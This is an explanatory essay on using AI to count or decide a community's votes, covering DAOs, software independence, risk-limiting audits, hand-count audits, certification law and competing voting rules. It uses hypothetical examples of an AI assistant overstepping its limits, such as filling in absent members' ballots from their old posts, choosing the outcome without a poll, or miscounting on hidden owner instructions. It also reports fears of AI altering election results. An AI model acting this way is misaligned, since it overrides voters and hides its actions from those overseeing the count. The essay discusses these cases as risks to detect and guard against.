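# Should an AI system count or decide a community's votes, and who should have the final say?

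## What happens between a ballot and a binding decision?

A vote is a way for a group to reach one decision that binds all its members, including those who wanted something else. Software already handles parts of this process. Scanners read paper ballots in public elections, websites collect the choices of forum users and club members, and some groups that hold money in common let a program release the money once enough members have approved. Newer AI systems, above all language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to read and write prose), could also explain the options, vote for members who are away, or choose the outcome. Whoever controls the computers may be able to set the result aside.

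Suppose an online community of 100 members has a shared fund. The members are considering three uses for the money: two more years of hosting for the site, an in-person gathering, or pay for a part-time moderator. They ask the community's AI assistant to "run the vote". The site's owner holds the administrator account, which lets her close, edit or delete a poll. Here, "administrator" means whoever has technical or legal control of the system on which a community votes.

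The request sounds like one job, but it is closer to ten.

### From the list of voters to the payment

Election offices write down the jobs involved in running a vote because they have to explain them to the public. The US Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports local election officials, describes twelve steps in its *Communicating Election and Post-Voting Processes Toolkit*, from registering voters to storing the ballots. MIT Election Lab's explainer *Election return reporting* starts after voters have cast their ballots and still lists five. A small community can do without the scanners and sealed boxes, but it still has to make most of the decisions behind them.

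Before voting starts, somebody has to decide who may vote. The 100 accounts may include a dozen that nobody has opened in years and a few that appeared last week, shortly before the vote. Including or excluding them can change the winner.

Next, somebody decides what is on the ballot. The community's ballot lists three uses for the money but no option to leave it in the fund, so a member who would rather save it can't vote for that. A slanted description can also take votes away from an option, though it does less damage than leaving the option out.

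Members then vote, so they need to know how and by when. In 2024 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gave users false information about ballot deadlines. X changed the chatbot to direct election questions to an official website after election officials from five states complained, according to Davis Austria's 2026 opinion piece in The Fulcrum, *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*. A member who votes on Friday because she was told the wrong deadline loses her vote if the poll closed on Thursday, and the count won't show the loss.

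Checking eligibility means applying the rule about who may vote to each ballot. With postal ballots, this often means comparing signatures. Ten North Carolina counties tested signature-matching software in 2024. The Fulcrum reports that it failed to match about 11 percent of signatures, and that human reviewers then approved most of those. The pilot did not affect whether any ballot counted. At the same rate, a checking program would challenge about 11 of the community's members if all 100 voted, and most of them would be who they claimed to be.

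Reading each ballot is trivial when members click a button. When they reply in prose, it isn't. What should anyone do with "hosting, unless the gathering turns out cheap"? Paper elections have the same trouble with circled names, crossings-out and stray marks, and in the EAC template a team of workers from both parties decides what the voter meant, with a judge to settle the cases on which the team can't agree. Arizona requires officials who review early ballots by hand to be unanimous, according to Voting Rights Lab's *The process continues*; failing that, the official in charge of the canvass decides. A consistent lean in doubtful cases moves votes from one option to another. (Lawyers separate ministerial acts, which the rules fully determine, from discretionary acts, which need the official's own judgement, and this stage has some of each.)

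The next step is the tally, which counts the valid votes for each option before any rule turns the counts into a result. Suppose 71 members vote, 30 for hosting, 27 for the gathering and 14 for the moderator. If the program credits two hosting votes to the gathering, the gathering leads 29 to 28. Whether anybody would notice depends on whether the system is software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

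A tally has no winner until somebody applies a voting rule, the procedure that turns votes into an outcome. If the option with the most votes wins, the money goes to hosting. If the community instead drops the last-place option and moves its 14 votes to those members' second choices, and nine of them prefer the gathering, the gathering wins 36 to 35.

A mistake at this stage put the wrong person on a school board in Oakland, California. Voters there ranked the candidates in November 2022, and some left the first choice blank. The county's software should have moved the next choice on those ballots up immediately, but someone had left the wrong setting on. Ballotpedia's *Tallying error in Oakland, Calif., led to inaccurate election results* (2023) describes how two organisations that favour ranked-choice voting found the error while auditing the results. With the right setting, the winner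 was Mike Hutchinson, who had come third in the original count. The winners of the county's other ranked contests did not change. McCune (2023) points out in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* that no candidate would have beaten every rival head to head, which made this result unusually sensitive to the details of the rule.

By the time the error came out, the county had already certified the other candidate, Nick Resnick. Certification is the formal declaration that a result is complete and official. In US elections it follows the canvass. Audits and recounts mostly test whether the machines counted correctly, while the canvass also covers the eligibility of every ballot and whether staff followed procedure, according to the EAC's *Guide to the Canvass*. The stages overlap in practice, and the EAC's *Canvassing & Certifying an Election* notes that officials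 still rule on unclear marks and doubtful voters during the canvass. State officials then attest that the tabulation and the canvass are complete and accurate, according to *The Voting Is Over What Happens Next*, a guide from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Any error not caught by then becomes part of the official result. The Alameda County registrar admitted the mistake on 28 December. Resnick still took office twelve days later, and his lawyer questioned whether the registrar had any authority to run the count again after certification.

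Somebody also has to carry out the result. In the community of 100, a person with access to the account has to send the money. Even if the count is flawless, an owner who dislikes the winning option can pay late, pay less or never pay.

The last stage is review or override. Hutchinson went to court, and on 6 March 2023 Judge Brad Seligman declared him the winner, as Ballotpedia's *Mike Hutchinson (California)* records. This kind of review checks whether the earlier stages followed the rules. An override is broader. It is any act by which someone other than the voters blocks, annuls or replaces a vote's result. The owner overrides the vote if she voids the poll, whether because 20 of the accounts turned out to be fake or because she wanted the moderator. Someone with power at this stage can undo a sound result by mistake or leave a bad one in place by refusing to act.

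### When a program makes the payment

Some groups have tried to carry out votes without relying on a person who controls the bank account. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, governs shared funds or software by votes on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it unnoticed. The group's rules are stored on the ledger as smart contracts, programs that run automatically when their conditions are met. If a proposal to spend money passes, the contract can send the money. The usual scholarly definition, given in Hassan and De Filippi's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2021), combines self-executing rules on a public blockchain with governance independent of central control.

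DAOs usually allocate votes by tokens, which members can buy and sell. If the community of 100 worked this way, a member with 51 percent of the tokens could settle an ordinary majority vote alone. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls this arrangement inherently plutocratic. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) cites earlier research which found that, in most DAOs, three wallets held more than half of the voting power exercised. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites one estimate that turnout in DAOs averages about 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in traditional corporations.

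A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) can be "autonomous" without an AI in charge. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, summed up the idea as "automation at the center, humans at the edges." When Hassan and De Filippi surveyed the field, it was still an open question whether a DAO must run without any human intervention. Many DAOs keep people involved. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a common arrangement in which members vote for free on Snapshot, a platform off the blockchain, and contracts on the blockchain carry out the result. Others use wallets that need several people's signatures, or time locks that delay a payment. IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* describes these as layers of human review for risky operations, useful when a contract has a flaw or an attacker has captured the vote. But if a delay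 gives someone with the power to cancel enough time to stop a theft, that person can also block a decision that the members properly made.

### Clerk, adviser, proxy or decider

So what did the community ask its assistant to do? "Run the vote" fits at least four roles.

As a clerk, the assistant opens a poll, collects and counts 71 ballots, and posts the totals of 30, 27 and 14. Hosting wins if a plurality is enough. Most of the members probably had this role in mind, and it is the closest to what ordinary election software has done for years, though according to The Fulcrum, AI does not yet count votes in US elections.

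As an adviser, an AI system explains or summarises. It might write a paragraph on each option, or condense a long argument about the gathering for members who missed it. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) lists summarising complex proposals among the jobs AI can do in a DAO, and *QOC DAO* (2025) describes a framework in which a language model analyses each proposal and gives voters a recommendation with its reasoning. An adviser casts no vote, but it can still do harm. Buterin noted how hard it is to separate making a decision from controlling all the information behind it, although he thought the distinction was real.

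A proxy votes on someone else's behalf. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) proposed "voting avatars", autonomous agents that would debate and vote for each citizen, partly to remedy low participation in direct democracy. *Slaying the Dragon* describes a similar agent for DAOs, which votes according to preferences its owner specified in advance, even on a Sunday night or during the summer holiday. It also warns that owners may change their minds and forget to tell the agent. Suppose the assistant notices that 29 members haven't voted and fills in their ballots based on their old posts, giving 8 votes to hosting, 17 to the gathering and 4 to the moderator. The totals become 38, 44 and 18, so the gathering wins.

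A decider chooses the outcome. The assistant could read the whole discussion, conclude that a moderator would do the members the most good, and announce that choice without opening a poll. Ailve DAO, a project mentioned in *Slaying the Dragon*, uses an AI agent to manage every proposal, including the voting, and the agent can control the results and pay out funds automatically. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) discusses the question of why a highly sophisticated AI process should not replace voting altogether.

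With the same request and the same members, hosting leads in the clerk's count, the gathering leads in the proxy's ballots, and the decider picks the moderator.

An AI system's role can also change over time or be hard to classify. *QOC DAO* proposes an AI that starts as a supporting tool and eventually becomes the principal decision-maker, once it is trusted enough and oversight is in place. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) raises the possibility of an "election" for every decision, with AI agents voting on behalf of the people concerned, provided the agents model those people's beliefs accurately. If a single system supplied the agents for 100 people, it would be hard to say whether the community had 100 proxies or one decision-maker.

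Some of an assistant's influence comes before the votes are counted. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the field by Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), describes work on AI that draws out people's preferences, suggests whom they might delegate a vote to, and designs the voting rule. The community never named a rule, so an assistant that counts correctly and gives the win to the option with the largest total has chosen one for the members, perhaps without anyone noticing that there was a choice to make.

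### Legitimacy and acceptance

Legitimacy is the moral standing of a decision or decision-maker to bind people, including those who disagree. Acceptance is people's willingness to treat a decision as binding. Researchers measure acceptance with surveys and experiments.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision legitimate, but on any account people can accept a decision that isn't. If the members never learn that the assistant filled in 29 ballots, they may all accept the gathering and even enjoy it. Their acceptance wouldn't settle whether the 30 who voted for hosting had any obligation to go along.

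Writers on the subject often confuse acceptance of a decision with the standing to make it. In 2013 two versions of the Bitcoin software disagreed about whether one entry in the ledger was valid, and the ledger split into two competing histories. Most of the mining pools (groups that combine computing power to extend the ledger) were on one branch, while most users were on the other. The pool operators met in an online chat and agreed to move to the users' branch, which overtook its rival after six hours. Buterin writes that the community saw this deliberate intervention as legitimate. He is reporting that the community accepted the decision, which leaves open whether the few people who controlled the machinery had the standing to make it.

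Before its assistant does anything, the community of 100 must decide which of the ten stages the assistant may automate and who, if anyone, may set aside the result after the members have voted. The second question is about the final say, meaning the power to settle a matter with no further appeal inside the system. The owner currently has it because she has the administrator account, and the members have never voted on that.

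## Can software be trusted to count the votes?

A fault in vote-counting software can change a result without anyone noticing, and nobody can feasibly prove that a large program has no such fault. The risk remains even though counting looks like the safest job to give a computer, since the rules are fixed and people make mistakes when they do this dull work late at night. Election researchers therefore mostly ask whether people could find out if the software were wrong.

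### Doing without trust in the software

Rivest and Wack (2006) coined the term “software independence” in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, a draft for the committee then writing US standards for voting equipment. Rivest (2008), a computer scientist at MIT, published a revised version under the same title.

The definition requires that an undetected fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A system can be full of bugs, or even contain code written to steal the election, and still qualify, as long as a changed outcome would leave evidence that people could find outside the program. Rivest doesn't count the code itself as evidence, because searching a complex program for faults that could change an outcome is too hard and too expensive for anyone who runs elections.

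To apply the definition, he imagines an attacker who can secretly replace any of the system's software with his own version. If the attacker could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. The attacker need not be real, and also represents a programmer who made an honest mistake that testing missed.

If an attacker replaces the software on a paperless touch-screen machine, a voter can press A and see the screen confirm a vote for A while the machine stores a vote for B. A recount can't help, because the machine's false record is the only thing to recount. An attacker can also make an optical scanner report any total, but the paper ballots that voters filled in and fed into it are still in the box, and people can count them. The scanner therefore passes the test that the paperless machine fails, even if the scanner's software is just as badly written.

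Members can check a language model's total only if they can check the list of votes it counted. If they can see the list and tell that it records their votes correctly, they can count it themselves, and the model is in the same position as the scanner. If they sent their votes to the model in private messages and see only "30, 27 and 14", they can no more check the total than they could with a paperless voting machine, even if the model has done well in tests.

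Rivest also distinguishes strongly software-independent systems, which let officials correct the outcome without running the election again, from weakly software-independent ones, which only let people discover that something went wrong. Rivest and Wack give the example of a touch-screen machine that also prints a paper record for the voter to check. If the law accepts the paper as the official ballot, officials can count it and declare the right winner, but if the paper can only serve as evidence of a fault, everyone may have to vote again.

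Even thorough testing before an election can miss faults in voting software. Rivest and Wack describe a machine that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes, but it held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be run again. They think a trial run on election day would probably have missed the fault. Malicious code is even harder to catch, because its author can write it to behave properly during tests. Officials can also confirm that a machine is running the approved version of the software, but that version may contain the error. Rivest therefore recommends a different approach: "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

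Software independence has two limits. First, a scanner system is software-independent even if nobody ever looks at the paper, because somebody could. (Rivest thought the audit should never be optional, however large the margin.) Second, the paper can be used to check only what is recorded on it. If polling staff record who has voted in an electronic list and keep no paper copy, Rivest would call that list software-dependent, because its software could hide the fact that there are more ballots than voters. The fake accounts in the community of 100 are a problem of this kind, and a perfect count of their ballots would not reveal them.

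### How a sample can check a count

Paper ballots only help if people check them. Counting every ballot by hand takes a long time in a large election, so some places use a risk-limiting audit. People check a sample of the paper ballots by hand, which caps the chance of confirming a wrong outcome. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, and all its counties now complete one before certification, according to The Fulcrum.

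*BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, describes a well-known audit method. Suppose the machines report 55 percent for Ana and 45 percent for Ben, and officials want a risk limit of 5 percent. The auditors start with the number 1 and draw a ballot at random from all the paper ballots. If it is for Ana, they multiply the number by 1.1, and if it is for Ben, by 0.9. Then they draw again. If the first three ballots are for Ana, Ben and Ana, the number goes from 1 to 1.1, then to 0.99, then to 1.089. When the number reaches 20, they stop and confirm the result. If it never does, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count decides who won.

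Each multiplier is the probability of drawing a ballot for that candidate if the machines are right, divided by the probability if the race was really a tie. For Ana, that is 0.55 divided by 0.50, or 1.1. For Ben, it is 0.45 divided by 0.50, or 0.9. So the running number measures how much better the sample fits the reported result than it fits a tie.

The stopping point of 20 comes from the risk limit, since 1 divided by 0.05 is 20. In a true tie, each draw is equally likely to multiply the number by 1.1 or by 0.9, so the average multiplier is 1. The auditors are then like a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If Ben really won, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller. The 5 percent limits how often the audit would approve a wrong result, which is different from the chance that an approved result is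 wrong.

If the reported shares are correct, the audit takes about 600 ballots on average. Each draw adds an average of 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.005, to the logarithm of the running number, which has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing the second figure by the first, before rounding, gives 598, and the true average is slightly higher because the last draw usually takes the running number a little past 20. A sample of 600 that splits exactly as reported, 330 to 270, brings the number to 20.2. If it splits 300 to 300 instead, the number falls to about 0.05 and the auditors keep drawing. Individual audits vary a lot, and one can take well over 1,000 ballots even when the machines were right.

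As long as the sample is a small part of the total, its expected size depends on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. If 600 ballots are enough for a city, they are enough for a whole country with the same margin. At 70 to 30, fewer than 40 ballots would usually be enough, while at 51 to 49 the expected sample is about 15,000. The community has 71 ballots and hosting is three votes ahead, so there is no point in sampling and somebody should count them all.

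An audit of this kind corrects wrong outcomes whatever their cause, including bugs, hacking and wrong settings. But it relies on the paper ballots being a true record of the vote. If someone has removed or added ballots in storage, auditors can sample them perfectly and still confirm the wrong winner. Auditors also need a list of where all the ballots are, so that every ballot has the same chance of selection. Verified Voting (2020), in a report on an audit in Orange County, California, noted that it can be hard to draw up this list without relying on the voting system, which would mean trusting the software under audit.

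### Who has to be able to follow the check?

Rivest is content if a voter, a technician or an auditor can detect a false result, but Germany's highest court has required more. In the 2005 federal election, about two million people in five states voted on Dutch-made Nedap computers, which stored the votes only in electronic memory. Two complainants challenged the election, and in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court held that using the machines had violated the constitution.

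The court reasoned that elections are a public matter, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the voting and the count themselves, "reliably and without any specialist knowledge of the subject", in the words of its summary, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009). A printout of the totals wasn't enough, because it showed only that the machine had processed as many votes as there were voters, not whether it had recorded those votes correctly. The court also noted that cheating with paper ballots takes hard work and risks discovery, while one change to a program can affect every vote on every machine that runs it.

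A federal technical institute had examined sample machines before the interior ministry approved them, but the ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. The court held that no official test could replace the citizens' own check. Publishing the reports or even the source code would not have helped much, because only specialists can evaluate them and the tests take place long before the vote. The court was also unpersuaded by the machines' speed, noting that the constitution doesn't require results soon after the polls close.

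Software could still count votes under this ruling. The court said that paper ballots read by a scanner, and machines that print a record for the voter to check, would be acceptable. It treated a count that nobody could check as a defect in the 2005 election, but not as evidence that the wrong people had won. It let the election stand because there was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been tampered with, the law had been unclear at the time, and the court gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in place than to the defect.

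This is awkward for cryptographic voting, which can offer impressive guarantees that only a small minority of voters could explain. In some of these systems, the voter takes home a receipt that lets her confirm her ballot was recorded without revealing how she voted. Others let anybody verify the official tally mathematically. Rivest counts most recent designs as strongly software-independent. Rivest and Wack say that in many of them, a voter who checks has at least a one in two chance of catching an altered vote. At that rate, if ten voters with altered votes check independently, the chance that none of them notices is less than 1 in 1,000.

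Rivest and Wack reply that voters need only a general idea of how a system works, just as people shop on secure websites every day without understanding the encryption. The comparison isn't very convincing. A shopper who pays the wrong amount can see it on her bank statement. But a voting receipt is designed to hide the vote, so the voter must understand the mathematics, or trust an expert who does, to connect it with her choice. The voters who most need convincing are those whose side has just lost, and they may not trust the experts.

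Very few people go to watch a paper count, so most citizens already rely on others to check it. But anyone who becomes suspicious can watch the next count and will understand what they see. The German court left open whether other technical methods could meet its standard, so it did not rule out cryptographic proofs. These proofs seem most useful as an extra check on ballots that ordinary people can recount. They suit a group as the only check if its members can follow them.

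### Would people count better?

Some people conclude that machines shouldn't count votes at all. In October 2026 the Potter County Republican Party in Texas asked a federal court to block certification of the state's results until people had counted every ballot in every precinct by hand. FOX 4's *Texas GOP group seeks hand count, block on election certification* reports that the party feared "rogue" AI programs could now break into voting systems, change the results and erase their tracks. The party didn't claim that Texas machines had ever miscounted. Two national Democratic groups replied that Texas could not accurately hand count millions of ballots before its deadlines.

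The next month, Idaho seemed to offer a direct comparison of counting by people and by machines. After primaries and general elections in even years, the state draws counties at random and hand counts one contest in selected precincts. In November 2026 the draw included Benewah County, which counts all its ballots by hand, and Washington County, which uses optical scanners. Both are small and rural, with similar numbers of voters. The Gem State Chronicle, a newsletter, compared the two using figures from the state's audit report.

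Benewah had reported 2,170 ballots in the selected precincts, but the auditors could find only 2,134. Most of the gap was in the St. Maries precinct, which had reported 31 ballots too many. The auditors attributed 11 of those to pages that absentee voters probably hadn't sent back, and could not explain the other 20. Some of the totals for individual options were also off by double digits. In Washington, the auditors found all 2,183 reported ballots, and their totals matched the scanners' exactly.

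The contrast is striking, but it comes from two counties, one contest and a few precincts in each. Benewah also made counting unusually hard by giving each voter up to five separate sheets of paper and having poll workers start counting after shifts of 13 or 14 hours. A county with one sheet per voter and fresh counters might have done much better. In the May 2026 primary, Owyhee County counted some ballots by hand and some by machine, and the auditors' count of all 1,443 ballots matched the county's for every candidate, according to the Idaho Secretary of State's *2026 Primary Election Audit Report* (2026). The newsletter's author was also not neutral, since he had argued against full hand counts the week before.

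The evidence that Washington's scanners were right is that people counted the ballots by hand and got the same numbers. If hand counts are unreliable, we need a reason to trust this one.

An Idaho audit team has five people. One calls out each vote while another watches the ballot and stops any mistake. Two more keep separate tallies and say "hash" together at every fifth vote. If one of them says it alone, the team goes back through the last few ballots to find the error. A team leader then compares the totals with the county's and investigates any difference. In Benewah this took six or seven hours for a single contest. At that pace, counting a million ballots would take roughly 15,000 hours of work for each contest, which suggests how much work the Texas plaintiffs were asking for. Careful hand counting works, but it is so slow that it makes more sense as a check than as the main count.

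In Adams County, the scanners recorded no vote for attorney general on 11 ballots where the voter had marked the candidate's party label instead of the oval. Using judgement as well as counting, the auditors could tell that seven of these voters had chosen one candidate and four the other. The winner carried the county by 1,552 to 599. Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho officials certify election results, review issues* (2026) reports that the audit changed no outcomes.

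Broader audits have found similar results. In the May primary, Idaho's auditors checked 16,501 ballots in eight counties and differed from the official results on one vote, because a scanner had read a fold through a candidate's oval on a postal ballot as a mark. The audit of the 2024 general election found small errors in six of the eight counties, with 12 affected ballots in the worst of them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho certifies election results, finds no major issues following audit* (2024). In Wyoming, all 23 counties hand counted a 5 percent sample in certain contests after the November 2026 election and confirmed their machines' accuracy. Campbell County found ten discrepancies, all of which its auditors attributed to the people counting by hand, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Several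 counties put the cost of the audit at about $500 or less.

Much bigger mistakes happened after the scanners had finished. In Latah County, Idaho, staff failed to upload one drive of early votes in November 2026, which left 2,343 of the county's 18,104 ballots out of the election-night totals. KIVI's *Latah County completes full recount after 2,343 ballots were missing* (2026) describes how officials noticed the error in a routine review and recounted all the paper. No outcome changed, but a school levy that needed 60 percent passed with 60.34. Gibbs's *Idaho election officials find 2,675 ballots left out of results* (2026) reports that Bannock County overlooked another 333 ballots. A year earlier, Elmore County had processed 388 ballots without saving and reporting all the results, and it too resolved the matter with a hand count, according to the Idaho Secretary of State's *Judicial Review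 Confirms Results of Elmore County Election* (2025). Checking that a program adds correctly won't catch this kind of error, so a community also needs to compare the number of votes in the total with the number of people who voted.

None of this disproves the fear behind the Texas lawsuit. An AI program that rigs the count and hides its tracks is a more skilled version of the attacker in Rivest's test. But the test already assumes that the attacker can replace all the software, so extra hacking skill doesn't help. The attacker still can't change marks on paper in a sealed box. If people check enough of that paper, they will catch the attacker without counting all of it.

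Idaho's audits are good evidence about how well its scanners work, but they are not risk-limiting and may not check enough ballots. In November, the auditors checked the attorney general's race in some counties and other contests elsewhere, and the state did not base the sample size on the margin in any of them. Auditing a close statewide race could require counting far more ballots than they did. The plaintiffs would have had a stronger case if they had asked for a sample large enough for each margin.

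### A language model and 71 votes

The claim that AI doesn't yet count votes in US elections comes from an opinion piece by a health informatics researcher, so it carries less weight than a statement from an election authority would. Members of an online community are free to try it themselves, for example by pasting 71 votes into a chat and asking for the totals.

A language model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time. Unlike an ordinary counting program, it has no counter that goes up by exactly one at each line. It can write out a running total, but if it skips a line or counts one twice, the error carries through to the end. It may also give a different total if someone asks again.

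Models may well become so accurate that they almost never miscount. That would make counting more convenient, but members would still need a way to notice the rare mistake, or a deliberate miscount if the owner has given the assistant instructions that members can't see.

It is better to ask the model to write a short program that goes through the list, adds one to the right option at each line and prints the three totals. The program gives the same answer every time on the same list. Any member can run it, and a member who doesn't trust it can write another or sort the votes in a spreadsheet. Members don't need to know whether the model wrote the program well, because a bad program's totals won't match everyone else's count. This goes further than publishing source code, which the German court thought of little use, because the members also have the votes. With 71 votes, they can skip the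 code and count by hand.

All of this requires a list that everyone can see and has reason to believe. The simplest way to provide one is to publish each member's name next to her vote. Each member can then check her own entry, anyone can count the votes, and a member who didn't vote will notice if she is listed as having voted. As with a show of hands, no one's vote is secret.

To keep the votes secret, the community can publish two lists. One gives the names of the 71 people who voted, without their choices. The other gives the 71 votes, each next to a code that only the voter knows. Voters can find their code and check the choice beside it. If the second list had 74 votes, someone would have added three. If the assistant has filled in ballots for absent members, either those members can see their names on the first list and object, or the second list will be longer than the first.

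Members should make up their own codes, long enough that no two will match by accident. If the software assigned the codes, it could give the same one to two people who both voted for hosting. Both would find their code beside the right choice, and neither would know that the other was looking at the same line. The software could then put a false vote on the spare line.

Enough voters also have to check their lines. Suppose someone switches two of the 30 hosting votes to the gathering, which is enough to change the result. If 15 of the 30 hosting voters check their lines, there is about a 24 percent chance that neither altered vote belongs to someone who checked. If 24 check, the chance drops to about 3 percent.

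A member might complain that she voted for hosting but the list shows the gathering next to her code. She may be right, she may regret voting for the gathering, or she may want to discredit the poll. The community knows that something may be wrong but can't tell what the true result was, so the arrangement is only weakly software-independent in Rivest's terms. That would be a disaster for a country, but a community of 100 can hold the vote again next week.

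A signed receipt showing each member's choice could settle such disputes, but it would also let her prove to someone else how she voted. Vote buyers and bullies need that proof to check that she voted as they wanted. The codes already create some of this risk, because a member can tell a buyer her code before the list comes out and he can look up her vote afterwards. The owner may also be able to identify voters from server logs by matching the time of each vote to the account that was online. Large elections have the same problem. In 2026, CBS News' *Voting equipment flaw could link Georgia voters to their ballots, experts say* reported that a weakness in Georgia's equipment could let people match ballot records to voters.

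Once identical paper ballots have mixed in a box, anyone can count them and nobody can tell whose is whose. In an online poll, the community has to trade some secrecy for a count that is easier to check, or the reverse, and the right balance depends on the vote. Few members would mind if others knew that they preferred hosting to a gathering, so the community can publish the names and get the stronger check. If the vote were on removing the owner, who can close any member's account, members would have good reason to want codes instead of names, and to want somebody other than the owner to run the poll.

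## When does counting become deciding?

If members can check the count, whoever runs the poll can't change it without being caught. But they can still affect the result without cheating wherever the rules leave them a choice. US election law deals with this by separating ministerial acts, which leave the official no choice, from discretionary ones. This distinction matters most at the end of an election, when somebody has to certify the result.

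### The duty to certify

Certification is generally ministerial in US states, meaning that officials must sign once they have finished the canvass. In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines, although they had no evidence of a fault. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify, and two of the three did. In October 2024 a judge in Fulton County, Georgia, rejected a board member's claim that she could withhold certification if she suspected fraud or error. He held that she could report her suspicions to the authorities but still had to certify.

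An official who may choose whether to certify a result has a vote that outweighs all the others. Suppose the community of 100 votes 70 to 1 for hosting, and the owner may decline to declare the result. She can stop hosting from winning by not signing, without persuading anyone or casting a ballot.

A duty to sign can also force officials to certify a wrong result, as Alameda County did in the Oakland school board race. But nobody had noticed that error before certification, so the power to refuse would not have helped. A court later corrected the result and, unlike a commissioner who refuses on a hunch, it had to hear both sides and give reasons.

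The same problem has come up in US presidential elections. Electors from each state choose the president, and Congress counts their votes on 6 January while the vice president presides. Sunstein (2023), in *The Rule of Law v. "Party Nature"*, describes the Constitution as vague about this process. A crisis over the 1876 election led to the Electoral Count Act of 1887, which he calls a major advance but exceedingly complicated and ambiguous. In January 2021 President Trump pressed his vice president, Mike Pence, to reject or delay votes for Joe Biden, but Pence, who was on the losing ticket, refused.

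Congress then passed the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022. The U.S. Code's *Counting electoral votes in Congress* (2022) now limits the vice president to "solely ministerial duties", apart from any exceptions in the same chapter. The vice president opens the certificates, hands them to the tellers, calls for objections and announces the result, but has no sole power to settle a dispute about electors or their votes.

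Disputes can still arise, and the Act assigns them to the two chambers of Congress. An objection needs signatures from a fifth of each chamber, which means 20 senators and 87 representatives if every seat is filled. Before the reform, one senator and one representative were enough. The Act permits objections on only two grounds, and the vote counts unless both chambers uphold the objection.

As the Cato Institute argued before the reform, most rules of the count are "not discretionary policy decisions", because the Constitution leaves few valid options. But the rest can decide an election. Congress may reject votes because the electors were not lawfully certified, or because their votes were not "regularly given". It removes the rejected electors from the total used to calculate a majority only when it rejects them on the first ground.

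Suppose one candidate has 267 votes, the other has 261, and Congress rejects the remaining ten. If it rejects them on the first ground, the total falls from 538 to 528, so a majority is 265 and the first candidate is president. If it rejects them on the second, a majority is still 270, nobody has one, and the House of Representatives chooses the president. Two elected chambers would have to agree on a judgement this important, which seems much safer than leaving it to the person reading out the totals.

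### One set of ballots, three winners

The community's assistant may have more discretion than a vice president had under the 1887 Act, because nobody has told it which voting rule to use. Suppose the community votes again on its three options, and this time all 100 members rank them from best to worst.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Hosting | Gathering | Moderator |
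| 35 | Moderator | Gathering | Hosting |
| 25 | Gathering | Moderator | Hosting |

Under plurality, only first choices count. Hosting wins with 40, against 35 for the moderator and 25 for the gathering.

Under instant runoff, the option with the fewest first choices drops out, and each of its ballots moves to that voter's next choice. The gathering drops out first. All 25 of its supporters prefer the moderator to hosting, so the moderator wins 60 to 40.

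Pairwise comparison determines which option would win each head-to-head contest. The gathering came last in first choices, but it would defeat either rival. It beats hosting 60 to 40, because everyone who put the moderator first prefers the gathering to hosting, and it beats the moderator 65 to 35.

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first-place ranking, one for each second and none for a third. The gathering wins again with 40 + 35 + 50 = 125 points, ahead of the moderator with 70 + 25 = 95 and hosting with 80.

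All four calculations are correct, and any member can check them. An audit of the ballots would find no error. The clerical work of applying a rule comes only after someone has decided which rule to use, and here that decision determines the result.

Choosing a counting rule is most dangerous after the ballots are in, because whoever chooses can see which option each rule would help. Something like this happened in a 2022 Wikipedia discussion about creating articles on a large scale, in which editors ranked seven options. The three volunteers who closed the discussion, RoySmith, Katie and TheSandDoctor (2022), explained in *Article creation at scale/Closing statement* that the wording of the question didn't make clear how to score the rankings, so they "needed to improvise" and used points. There is no sign that they favoured an option, and they disclosed the method. But the choice of rule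 can change the result, as in the community's vote, where points would have picked the gathering and a count of first choices picked hosting.

Asking the members to choose the rule at that stage wouldn't help much. If each voted for the rule that favours her first choice, 40 would want plurality, 35 instant runoff and 25 pairwise comparison or Borda. They would then need another rule to choose among these. Agreeing on a rule is much easier before anyone knows what the options are.

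### What May and Arrow proved

With only two options, there is much less to argue about. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. It always gives an answer, which may be a tie. It treats all voters alike and both options alike. If an option is tied or ahead and a voter moves towards it, that option wins.

If the members accept those conditions, an AI can therefore simply use majority rule for a choice between two options. Requiring a two-thirds majority to spend the fund wouldn't treat the options alike, because 34 members out of 100 could block the spending. A community may want this protection for some decisions, but the AI shouldn't add it unless asked. May's theorem also takes the two options as given. If somebody leaves the gathering off the ballot, the moderator beats hosting 60 to 40, even though the gathering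 would have beaten both.

With three or more options, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can do everything people might reasonably ask of it. He considered rules that turn the voters' rankings into one ranking for the group, and he set these conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings that the voters submit, and the group's ranking is consistent. If it puts hosting above the gathering and the gathering above the moderator, it puts hosting above the moderator.
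- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

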